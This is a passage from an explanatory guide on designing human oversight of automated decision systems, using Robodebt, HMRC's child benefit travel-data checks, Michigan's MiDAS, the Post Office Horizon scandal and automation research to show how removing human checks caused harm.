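# Designing Human Oversight of Large Automated Systems

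## What people do in a large automated system

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people or money. Welfare agencies use such systems to start and stop payments, lenders to score borrowers, exam authorities to adjust grades, and ride-hailing firms to match drivers with passengers. Some use AI, but many do not. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates privacy in the EU's own institutions, counts predefined rules and ordinary programmed logic as automated decision-making, along with machine learning. Robodebt, for example, the Australian scheme that sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, worked by comparing two sets of income figures.

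Human oversight is the work people do to keep a large automated system from causing harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it around two activities, monitoring what the system does and intervening when necessary. They add that an organisation has to set up oversight deliberately, by giving the job to particular people and training them for it. This is ordinary management when the system makes a few hundred decisions a week, but when it makes millions, someone has to choose which parts of the system the few available people will oversee.

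### One claim, from intake to appeal

Suppose a woman receives a monthly housing benefit that stops in any calendar month when she earns more than $1,800. Her employer pays her $1,100 every four weeks, which makes thirteen paydays a year. About once a year, two paydays fall in the same month and her recorded earnings reach $2,200, so she loses that month's benefit even though her wage hasn't changed. This could happen at any agency that counts earnings by calendar month when people are paid on a different cycle.

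| Stage | What the software does | What a person could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Data in | Attaches the employer's payroll report to her claim | Check that the figures cover the right person and period |
| Rule or model | Adds up the month's pay and compares 2,200 with 1,800 | Write the rule, try it on odd pay cycles, change it |
| Decision | Marks the claim "over limit, stop" | Approve or refuse the stop before it takes effect |
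| Notice | Sends her a letter | Answer when she rings to ask what it means |
| Payment | Withholds the month's money | Halt a payment run in which stops have suddenly jumped |
| Appeal | Logs her objection and puts it in a queue | Look at the payslips and reverse the decision |

These posts differ greatly in what they can achieve. Someone who properly tests the rule protects every claimant it would have affected. A caseworker at the decision stage protects one claimant at a time. An appeals officer helps only the people who complain, and by then they may already be behind on rent.

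It can also be hard to tell at which stage a decision is made. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies human roles, discusses the *SCHUFA* ruling, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself amount to an automated decision. A clerk who signs the refusal letters may therefore be acting after the decision has been made, regardless of job title.

### In, on and over the loop

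The usual vocabulary places people by their relation to a "loop", the cycle in which the system takes in data and acts on it.

With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. When the software proposes to stop the woman's benefit, nothing happens until a caseworker opens the file. If the caseworker notices two payslips dated four weeks apart, the woman keeps her benefit. The drawback is that someone has to open every file. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described human intervention in every decision cycle as neither possible nor desirable in many cases.

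With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The software stops the woman's benefit, and a supervisor with a screen listing the day's stops can cancel this one. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* defines the arrangement by its default. If nobody intervenes, the process still yields a decision, which the person can only prevent, change or override. When the reviewer is off sick, a system with a human in the loop keeps paying the woman until someone gets to her file, while a system with a human on the loop stops her payment. A human in the loop is not automatically the kinder design, though, because someone making a new claim is harmed by waiting. Another problem with the on-the-loop role is that a supervisor who studies the list and rightly cancels nothing produces exactly the same outcomes as one who never looked.

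With a **human over the loop**, people set the system's rules and limits and review its overall results. Nobody reads this woman's file. A policy team chose the 1,800 limit and the calendar month, and every quarter it reviews how many payments stopped and how many appeals succeeded. The team might notice that payments stop more often for people paid every four weeks and rewrite the rule. The change would come too late to help her this year, but in time for the next double payday.

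**End-to-end automation** means that a case runs from intake to outcome with no person involved. The term describes how a single case is handled, so people can still be over the loop. The PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, gives an example in its 2020 model framework for AI governance. Grab, a ride-hailing company, allocates each trip without human involvement, while its staff keep reviewing how well the model performs.

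Official usage is looser than these definitions. The PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. The Commission's "on the loop" also covers intervention during the system's design, and its nearest equivalent to "over" is "human-in-command", which includes the power to decide against using the system at all. In *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, the person over the loop has strategic oversight but not granular control. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the loop metaphor is harmful because it lets organisations suggest safety without saying what the human does. They have a point, since a buyer or an inspector learns very little from "there is a human in the loop" without also knowing what that human sees and what happens if the human does nothing.

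### Levels of automation

Engineers have a finer scale, which came out of Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) work on the remote control of underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Its ten levels run from a person who does everything to a computer that acts without consulting anyone. The step that matters most for the benefit claim is near the middle, between a level where the computer acts only if the person approves (in the loop) and the next, where it acts unless the person objects in time (on the loop).

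A single ladder of automation levels can only represent cases in which more automation means less human control. The STS Roundtable, a network concerned with the design of work, reports this criticism, along with Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead considers which of four functions to automate, and how far: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. A benefits agency could fully automate the payroll feed and the bank transfer, let software do the sums, and still leave a caseworker to decide whether to stop someone's money. The question of how automated a system is therefore needs a separate answer for each function, and a supplier's answer about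 one gives little information about the rest.

### Two kinds of error, and one rule across many cases

The woman on four-week pay is a false positive, a case the system flags or penalises although nothing is wrong with it. A false negative is a case with something wrong that the system lets through, such as a claimant with undeclared cash earnings whose payments continue. For a given rule and given data, tightening the check usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

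Even a check that seems accurate can produce more false positives than correct flags when sound claims greatly outnumber overpaid ones. Suppose an agency has 200,000 claims, of which 1%, or 2,000, are overpaid. A check that catches 90% of these finds 1,800 and misses 200. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 198,000 sound claims, that adds 9,900 false positives. About 85% of the 11,700 flags would then be on people's claims that were in order.

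The balance between false positives and false negatives depends on whose losses matter more, a judgement that data cannot settle. Suade, a firm whose AI helps banks comply with financial regulation, normally tunes its model to favour false positives. According to the PDPC, some of Suade's users told the firm they preferred false negatives, so it keeps people over the loop to adjust the tuning. The same product also needs a human in the loop to read the results, because this takes expertise and mistakes are expensive.

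The two errors also differ in how likely people are to report them. Someone whose benefit is wrongly stopped has a reason to complain, while someone who is overpaid usually keeps quiet. An agency that learns about its mistakes only from appeals will therefore hear almost entirely about wrongly stopped benefits.

Automation also changes how errors spread. A clerk working by hand might misread the woman's payslips, but another clerk might well read them correctly, and the same clerk might get it right next year. Software applies the rule identically each time. If 10,000 of the agency's claimants are on four-week pay and two paydays together put them over the limit, the rule wrongly stops 10,000 payments in a year, all within that one group of workers. A mistake in a clerks' manual can also cause repeated errors, but many clerks have to apply it, and any of them may question it.

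This happened in Britain in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades from each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Not all of those grades were wrong, since teachers can be generous, but any flaw in the formula reached every student to whom it applied at once. A single edit can also repair such a rule for everyone, which is not possible with clerks' scattered mistakes, but someone has to notice the pattern and have the authority to act on it.

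### Why organisations automate anyway

There are good reasons to automate individual decisions, and the most obvious is speed. Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Reviewing each for only ten seconds would take over 800 people working at any moment, while passengers waited. The PDPC adds that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life. Benefit claimants gain from speed as well, since an automatic award can arrive the same day. Consistency matters for its own sake, because two people with the same facts ought to get the same answer whichever office they visit. Software also makes each extra case very cheap, and the money an agency saves on routine claims could in principle pay for more careful work on difficult ones.

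In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) starts from the designer's belief that operators are unreliable and inefficient, and she partly agrees. When a decision can be fully specified, a computer can make it faster, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly than a person can.

Adding a person to an automated system does not reliably improve it. The EDPS cites a warning by Crootof and colleagues that a hybrid system can combine the worst of both, with people slowing the machine down and their biases making its results less consistent. Designers need a reason to include a human check as well as a reason to leave one out.

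### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Her paper is about what happens to the operator after engineers have automated everything they can.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge calls what is left an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the operator often gets little support in doing them. Designers' own mistakes can also be a major source of operating problems.

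The remaining work is harder, and the operator gets less practice at it. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the automatic controls may become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall what they use often and learn a process properly only by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators must take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

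Drawing on vigilance studies going back to Mackworth in 1950, Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

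Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator is given what she calls an impossible task. The organisation installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but now asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. Nobody can check in real time whether such a machine is following its rules correctly, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear on what basis the operator can do this. She also concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

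Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks carries over well from a control room to a benefits office. If software settles the simple claims, caseworkers see mainly the conflicting records and odd household arrangements, and new recruits never learn on the easy ones. Time pressure in a benefits office depends on management. Bainbridge's operators might have minutes or seconds, and she closes by observing that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A caseworker with an hour and a telephone has a fair chance of working out four-week pay, but one with a target of several hundred files a day is under pressure much like the operators'. Her paper is an argument assembled from other people's studies, so how much skill people lose in a given job has to be measured in that job.

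Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a caseworker may have both payslips in front of her and still confirm "over limit, stop" because the screen recommends it.

If reviewers do this routinely, a system that nominally has a human in the loop runs much like one without. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this, and recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as though it were operating alone. An inspector can sensibly start from the same presumption until the organisation shows that its reviewers sometimes disagree with the system and that their disagreement changes the result.

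### The order of the work

Someone designing or evaluating the human part of such a system does best to start with past failures, finding out which human check was missing and whether anyone chose to keep supervision thin. The next step is to decide what may run without a person, and only then to work out how many reviewers the remaining cases need and what those reviewers must have in order to disagree with the machine. Trading and payment systems move too fast for case-by-case review, so people need ways to stop them. People affected by a decision need someone who can reverse it. After that comes checking the system as a whole, which Gaube and colleagues divide into real-time, systemic and compliance layers, and then the newer problem of supervising AI agents without losing the skill to do so. The last question is which roles a society should keep for people, even where software would do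 the job well.

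## Finding which human check was removed: three benefit systems

After an automated system has harmed people, an investigator can identify the missing human checks by first listing every point at which a person used to handle a case. For each point, the investigator notes what the person looked at, especially anything the software did not have, and what the person could do about a problem. The investigator then makes the same list for the system after the change. Comparing the two lists shows which checks disappeared, which moved to a later stage, and which continued with less information. The common explanation that "there was no human in the loop" is often inaccurate and does not identify which check was missing.

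The investigator then finds out who removed each check, on what authority, and why. Minutes and internal audits help, as do the staff who used to do the checks, because they know what sort of mistakes the checks caught.

Outcomes come last because they are easy to misread. An organisation that drops a check usually changes other things around the same time, such as the number of cases it opens or the data it searches, and any of these can change the error rate. The rates before and after are also comparable only if they cover the same kind of case.

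### Child benefit: a look at wage records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, also pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but once a claim has started, HMRC may have no contact with the family until the child turns 16. If the family moves abroad without reporting it, payments can continue for years. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to find these families with passenger data that airlines send to the Home Office, the interior ministry.

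The data record an intention to travel, so someone who cancels a trip at the last minute can still appear to have left. Since HMRC used only flight data at first, someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. The Home Office advised HMRC that the data could not establish where a person lived and could only be a starting point for enquiries.

In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants and got back 4,262 who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced compliance staff then looked for these people in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. Someone still earning British wages probably lived in Britain. The check took some judgement, because pensions from former employers and company directors' salaries are poor evidence of residence. It removed 12%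 of the matches, and those families kept receiving their payments. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the other 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence. It eventually found 61% of them ineligible.

HMRC began a much larger rollout in August 2025 and had opened 23,794 enquiries by October. It opened more than 5,000 a week at the peak, compared with fewer than 100 a week in the pilot.

| | 2024 pilot | First rollout, August–October 2025 | Relaunch, from March 2026 |
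|---|---|---|---|
| Check of wage records | Experienced staff, before any contact | Dropped from the start of the process; simplified version added in late October | Restored, before any contact |
| Suspension of payments | At once | At once | Only after a month without a reply |
| Questions on the first form | 14 | 73 for travel to Europe, 18 for elsewhere | 15 |
| Proof of residence | Documents | Documents, or a phone call from late October | Fewer documents, online from April |

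HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making. Its staff made each of the 23,794 decisions to suspend a payment in the rollout. But they no longer had the wage records, and the travel match was their main evidence. An inspector who only asked whether a person approved each suspension would have found no difference between the pilot and the rollout.

The decision to drop the check came from a workshop in May 2025 attended by analysts and by operations and policy staff. HMRC had planned to use employees with compliance experience from its tax credits work. When they were delayed, it brought in temporary staff, judged the PAYE check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. An internal audit later found that the project had no single senior owner and that nobody had formally assessed the risk of the change.

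In *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) said the check was removed "to streamline the process at an operational level". The staffing explanation is more useful because it shows the alternatives. HMRC could have waited for the experienced staff, opened fewer cases, or trained the temporary staff, as it did in late October when it taught them a simplified version of the check. Lack of money does not seem to have been the obstacle. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, 15 investigators had run the pilot, and the government had funded 180 new staff for the wider programme of fraud and error work.

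### What the missing check did to the results

To compare the pilot with the first rollout, the National Audit Office counted every match that HMRC investigated, including those that a PAYE check cleared. HMRC confirmed 54% of these matches as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the first rollout.

Dropping the check cannot have directly caused that fall. Both totals include the families whom a PAYE check cleared, whether HMRC cleared them before stopping their money or weeks afterwards. Moving the check changes who goes without payments in the meantime, but not how many of the matched families had really moved abroad.

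One likely cause is that the Home Office searched five years of travel in the rollout, up from 12 months in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. A longer search picks up families who went away, came back and have lived in Britain ever since, and even parents whose child was born after the absence.

HMRC says the fall happened because it began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. The auditors think this probably lowered the standard of proof. If so, some families who counted as eligible in the rollout would have failed in the pilot. The simplified PAYE check was also more generous to claimants than the original. So the fall may come partly from a real increase in false positives and partly from a change in how HMRC identified them, and the published figures do not separate the two.

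Between 3,000 and 5,300 families probably lost payments because nobody had looked at their wage records first. When HMRC ran the simplified version of the check on the suspended cases, it cleared 5,327 of them, or 22%. The original check would have cleared around 3,000, at the pilot's rate of about one match in eight.

That leaves another 8,829 eligible families whom the PAYE check did not clear. The check cannot help self-employed people, for example, because they are not in PAYE. These 8,829 families lost payments because HMRC suspended first and asked afterwards. It had done the same in the pilot, where 1,411 of the 3,656 suspended families (39%) were eligible, but HMRC took the 61% who were not as support for suspending at once. HMRC also reasoned that stopping the money would prompt people to get in touch, according to an internal document reported in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit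 crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

Press coverage concentrated on Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of a local airport and come home through Dublin and across the land border. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants there and found 744 of them eligible, a false positive rate of 90%. These claimants were too few to explain the overall result, since excluding them raises the share found ineligible by only about one percentage point. But their cases show how a pilot can miss a regional problem. An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, too few to expose the problem (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*).

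HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had assumed for the year. It also handled more than 22,500 calls from the people affected, so it ended up doing by telephone some of the work it had avoided at the start. By April 2026 it had paid 51 claimants a total of £3,200 in compensation.

The relaunch in March 2026 restored the PAYE check and gave families a month to reply before any suspension. The month to reply matters more for the 8,829. HMRC also added ferry and rail data, and excluded both people from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland and parents whose child was born after the absence. HMRC started with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled each one.

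Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September letter that almost half of the first 650 or so cases to close in the relaunch were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. This comparison overstates the improvement in targeting, because the first rollout's total includes people whom the PAYE check cleared after suspension, whereas the relaunch removes such people before it starts counting. Without them, the first rollout's rate was about 49%. The relaunch figure may still rise, because ineligible cases take longer to close.

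### Why HMRC's 71% became the auditors' 59%

In January 2026 HMRC told MPs that by the end of December it had resumed payments to 17,048 of the 23,794 families, or 71%. It had found only 1,109 ineligible, and about 5,600 cases were still open. The auditors, using figures from April, counted 59% as eligible, or about 14,200 families, nearly 3,000 fewer than HMRC. Cases closed between December and April don't explain the difference, because they should have added to the number of families cleared.

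The main reason is that HMRC had recorded its cases wrongly. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises the letter in which HMRC admitted this. HMRC's earlier figures had included people whom staff assessed at the start but never opened an enquiry into. The corrected table that Marks later published shows 12,800 families (54%) confirmed as eligible at the end of December, and 10,000 cases still open. The eligible share rose to 59% by April and 61% by late July.

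Timing can also mislead anyone who investigates a failure while it is still going on. People who still live at their address answer letters quickly, but people who have emigrated often do not answer at all, and HMRC has to wait before it can close their cases. By the end of December, HMRC had found only 1,000 families ineligible, and 93% of the cases it had closed had turned out to be eligible. An investigator who looked only at those closed cases would have thought the travel data were nearly worthless, but two months later HMRC had found 9,600 families ineligible.

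### Robodebt: a question to the employer

For years before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services had compared benefit recipients' declared earnings with tax office data. The Robodebt Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes the older procedure. Each year the department selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the highest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation and, if there wasn't, required the employer to provide more specific pay details. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these steps.

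Under Robodebt, recipients received a letter telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they did not give an acceptable explanation, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the period in question and treated the result as their fortnightly earnings. It did the same for people who went online and confirmed that the annual figure was correct, and the department did not warn them that it would use the figure this way.

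Suppose a man works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. He then loses his job and claims a benefit of A$700 a fortnight for the other 13, truthfully reporting that he has no earnings. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | July to December, working | January to June, on benefit |
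|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging (A$26,000 ÷ 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$700 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None claimed | A$250 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

The averaged income is A$900 over the threshold, which cuts his benefit by A$450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty brings it to A$6,435, although he owes nothing.

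Another person with the same annual total might have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hidden it while on benefit. That person really would owe A$5,850. No formula based on that total could tell the two people apart, but someone with the employer's pay records could do it in minutes. The software could narrow the period if the employer had given exact dates, and in this example the dates July to December would have produced no debt. But employers only had to state the financial year.

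Non-replies were therefore critical, and the department had reason to expect many. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Many of the debts were years old, and the department sent the letters to whatever address it still had.

The officials who designed the scheme removed the old checks to save money. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching, and the Royal Commission found that minimal contact with staff was vital to those savings. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. They planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, about 14 times what officers would have completed at their previous rate of 20,000 a year. LSJ, a journal for lawyers, reported that as Christmas 2016 approached, the department was sending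 more than 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of reviews officers had previously done in a year.

The plan also assumed that unreviewed files would contain debts much like those officers had already found. The Royal Commission thought this unlikely. Officers had been choosing the files with the largest discrepancies, and those had probably yielded most of the money already. This complicates any before-and-after comparison, because a system that expands from the most suspicious cases to all of them would find a smaller share of real overpayments even if it checked each one as carefully as before.

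In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The commission cleared four other people.

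About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Royal Commission linked the scheme to at least three suicides, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*. A court approved that settlement, Australia's largest from a class action, in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) put the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings promised for the whole package.

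IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission describing "removing the human element" as "a key factor in the harm it did". The evidence supports this if "the human element" means the work compliance officers used to do. Staff ran a manual version of the scheme in 2015, and they too relied on tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. A person applying the averaging rule takes longer than a computer but produces the same false debt.

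The government responded partly by hiring, and its minister for government services said in 2023 that it had created thousands of permanent posts. Those employees can prevent a repeat if they have the time and authority to ask employers for pay records. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended genuine consultation with frontline staff when the agency designs new programmes. Compliance officers who had spent years resolving such discrepancies could have explained how often they arose because someone had worked for only half the year.

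### MiDAS: the decision that someone had committed fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The system compared claims with employers' records, decided whether the claimant had committed fraud and imposed penalties. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reported that the state's technology department had described the system as designed to operate "without human intervention", so removing people was part of the specification. MiDAS made decisions this way until August 2015, on claims dating back as far as 2007, according to Government Technology. Since then, only trained staff have been allowed to decide that a claimant committed fraud.

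Of the three cases, only this one has official error rates for findings made with and without human involvement in the same period. They come from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which the agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, published after a review of every unappealed fraud penalty from those two years.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
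|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

A figure of 93% is also widely cited. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported it from an earlier, partial review, in which the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings. The 85% figure is the better one to use because it covers all the computer-only findings that people had not appealed.

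The investigators very likely contributed to the large gap between 85% and 44%, but the figures do not show how much. The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and its review does not explain how it chose which cases to send them. If it sent them the cases with stronger evidence, their error rate would have been lower even if they had approved every case.

The review also covers only cases that ended in a penalty, so it omits the false accusations that investigators prevented by dropping a claim. A rough calculation shows how many could be missing. Suppose that 85% of the cases sent to investigators were wrong to begin with, as in the computer-only group, and that investigators never dropped a case of real fraud. The review upheld about 12,650 of their findings. If those were 15% of the cases they received, investigators started with about 84,000 cases and dropped about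 62,000. If they dropped anything like that many, they prevented a great many false accusations. If they dropped only a few hundred, most of the gap came from the choice of cases. Anyone evaluating a review team should first ask how many cases it dropped.

In most of the cases where a fraud finding was reversed, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was worst at judging intent, which is hard to infer from wage records alone. Its errors were still serious, because a fraud finding carried a penalty on top of the repayment, and the agency had to refund more than $20.8 million.

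The most informative figures cover the mistakes that investigators missed. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for the reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, the same error as Robodebt but over a shorter period. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the eight spent on unemployment benefit.

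They may have had little chance of catching it. The agency itself had adopted quarterly averaging as proof that someone had worked, and the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice only later. Even during the review, many employers would not provide a weekly breakdown, and the agency reversed those findings because it could not prove them. Some of those claimants may have been working, so the 44% probably overstates how often investigators were wrong about the facts.

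The agency's 2017 settlement of a lawsuit over MiDAS addressed both problems. It committed the agency to having trained staff review every potential fraud case and to obtaining wage records that it could match to particular weeks (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Without those records, staff would have been reviewing the same quarterly totals.

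In March 2026 Michigan's health department told legislators that an AI tool was helping employees read through food assistance cases line by line before payment, so that they could check more of them. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported that this had revived worries about MiDAS. Unlike MiDAS, the tool is supposed to add a check that most cases would not otherwise get. Whether it does will depend on how many cases employees read in full before they had the tool, and whether they still read the ones in which it finds nothing wrong.

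## Judging whether thin supervision was a choice

In each of the three benefit systems, officials removed or weakened a check that people used to make. Some critics go further and argue that when automated systems harm people, the usual cause is minimal supervision that somebody chose. Minimal supervision means that the staffing, time or authority for human checks is well below what catching the system's expected errors would take. The argument needs four premises:

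1. The organisation could have paid for more human checking.
2. That checking would have caught the errors.
3. The people in charge knew this, or could have found out.
4. They declined it to save money.

An organisation may still be at fault if one of these is false, but the remedy will be different. For example, if extra reviewers would have approved the same bad decisions, hiring them would have cost money without helping anyone.

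### Whether the organisation could have paid

The software engineer Dan Luu wrote "Diseconomies of scale", an essay about what gets worse as companies grow. In it, he responds to people at large technology companies who say their systems must be fully automated because nobody could afford to run them by hand.

Meta made a pre-tax profit of $47 billion in 2023. Luu imagines it hiring 1.6 million more moderators and support staff at $30,000 a year each, which he considers a very good income in most of the countries where moderators work. That would add one worker for every few thousand users and cost $48 billion a year, about as much as the profit. He concludes that companies like Meta could employ enough competent people to review doubtful cases but choose to keep the profit, a choice he says one can defend.

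Luu's calculation shows that Meta had a great deal of money it could have spent on checking, but not how much checking it needed, because Luu started from the budget rather than the number of cases. The calculation also leaves out managers, offices and payroll taxes, and no company could give up its whole profit for long. Luu says he isn't recommending that.

His more practical idea is for the software to flag ambiguous cases and for people to review only those. Suppose there are a million of these a day and each takes ten minutes. If a reviewer spends six hours a day on cases and works 220 days a year, the platform needs about 46,000 reviewers. The table doubles their wages to allow for overheads.

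| | Cases a day | Reviewers | Wages and overheads | Share of Meta's 2023 profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luu's illustration | 35 million | 1.6 million | $96 billion | 204% |
| Many ambiguous cases | 5 million | 230,000 | $14 billion | 29% |
| Fewer ambiguous cases | 1 million | 46,000 | $2.8 billion | 6% |

With overheads included, the targeted versions are affordable but Luu's illustration is not. The case numbers are invented, and outsiders rarely know the real ones, so a company that calls human review unaffordable should have to say how many ambiguous cases it has and how long each takes to review. Targeted review would still miss cases in which the software was confident and wrong.

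Similar companies' behaviour is also evidence. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Big Tech and the reality of scaling customer support*, a former Uber and Skype engineer describes how Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, forwarded customers' complaints to the responsible team with just a question mark. The team then had to fix the problem and report back. Apple gives its teams targets for customer satisfaction. So a very large company can choose to take complaints seriously, but answering complaints well is different from preventing errors. Luu, for example, calls Amazon notorious for selling counterfeit memory cards.

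A public agency makes no profit, but it usually has a forecast of how much money automation will save. If the old checks would have cost less than the forecast savings, the agency could have kept them and still expected to save money.

### Whether more people would have caught the errors

Extra staff can help only if they can notice a mistake and act on it. Luu's *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans* (2015) describes booking an MRI scan for a painful jaw, which took 32 steps. The hospital had sent his dentist a referral form that nobody outside the hospital could legally complete. When the form came back filled in wrongly, the staff threw it away without contacting the dentist. Luu argues that software can already do as well as indifferent people in a badly designed system, and that a significant fraction of service jobs fit this description. A 2023 update adds the example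 of a tyre shop where the man at the desk wrote down about a third of what Luu asked for.

These are one customer's anecdotes, but they expose a weakness in the staffing argument. A company could hire all 1.6 million people and get little from them if it gave them a bad process. "Diseconomies of scale" gives an example from a former Facebook support worker. For several months, a carelessly worded policy allowed most photographs of mutilated animals to appear without a warning screen. The reviewers could see this was wrong, but using common sense could lower their quality scores.

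#### Horizon

Branches of Britain's Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Bugs sometimes made a branch's accounts show losses that had never happened. The Post Office demanded the money from the postmasters who ran the branches and prosecuted some of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that many hundreds of people had been wrongly convicted and many thousands had been wrongly held responsible for losses.

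People were involved at every stage, including helpline staff, investigators, lawyers and judges. One postmaster, Mrs Stubbs, rang the helpline many times and kept her own paper records to work out where her shortfalls came from. Post Office staff tried to get an explanation from Fujitsu, according to the High Court's judgment in *Post Office Group Litigation*, but the shortfalls remained unexplained.

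More helpline staff would probably only have answered Mrs Stubbs's calls sooner. The Post Office treated Horizon's figures as reliable, so its employees looked for a fault in the branch. The Law Gazette reported that in 2019 a High Court judge compared its denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". A useful reviewer would have needed Fujitsu's records of known bugs and the authority to drop a demand when the loss might not be real.

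Faulty software explains why the false losses appeared. It doesn't explain why the Post Office pursued people over them for so long.

#### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of many families' childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. The tax authority, which runs the scheme, took what officials called an "all or nothing" approach. Under this approach, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had to return the whole year's allowance, according to the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law.

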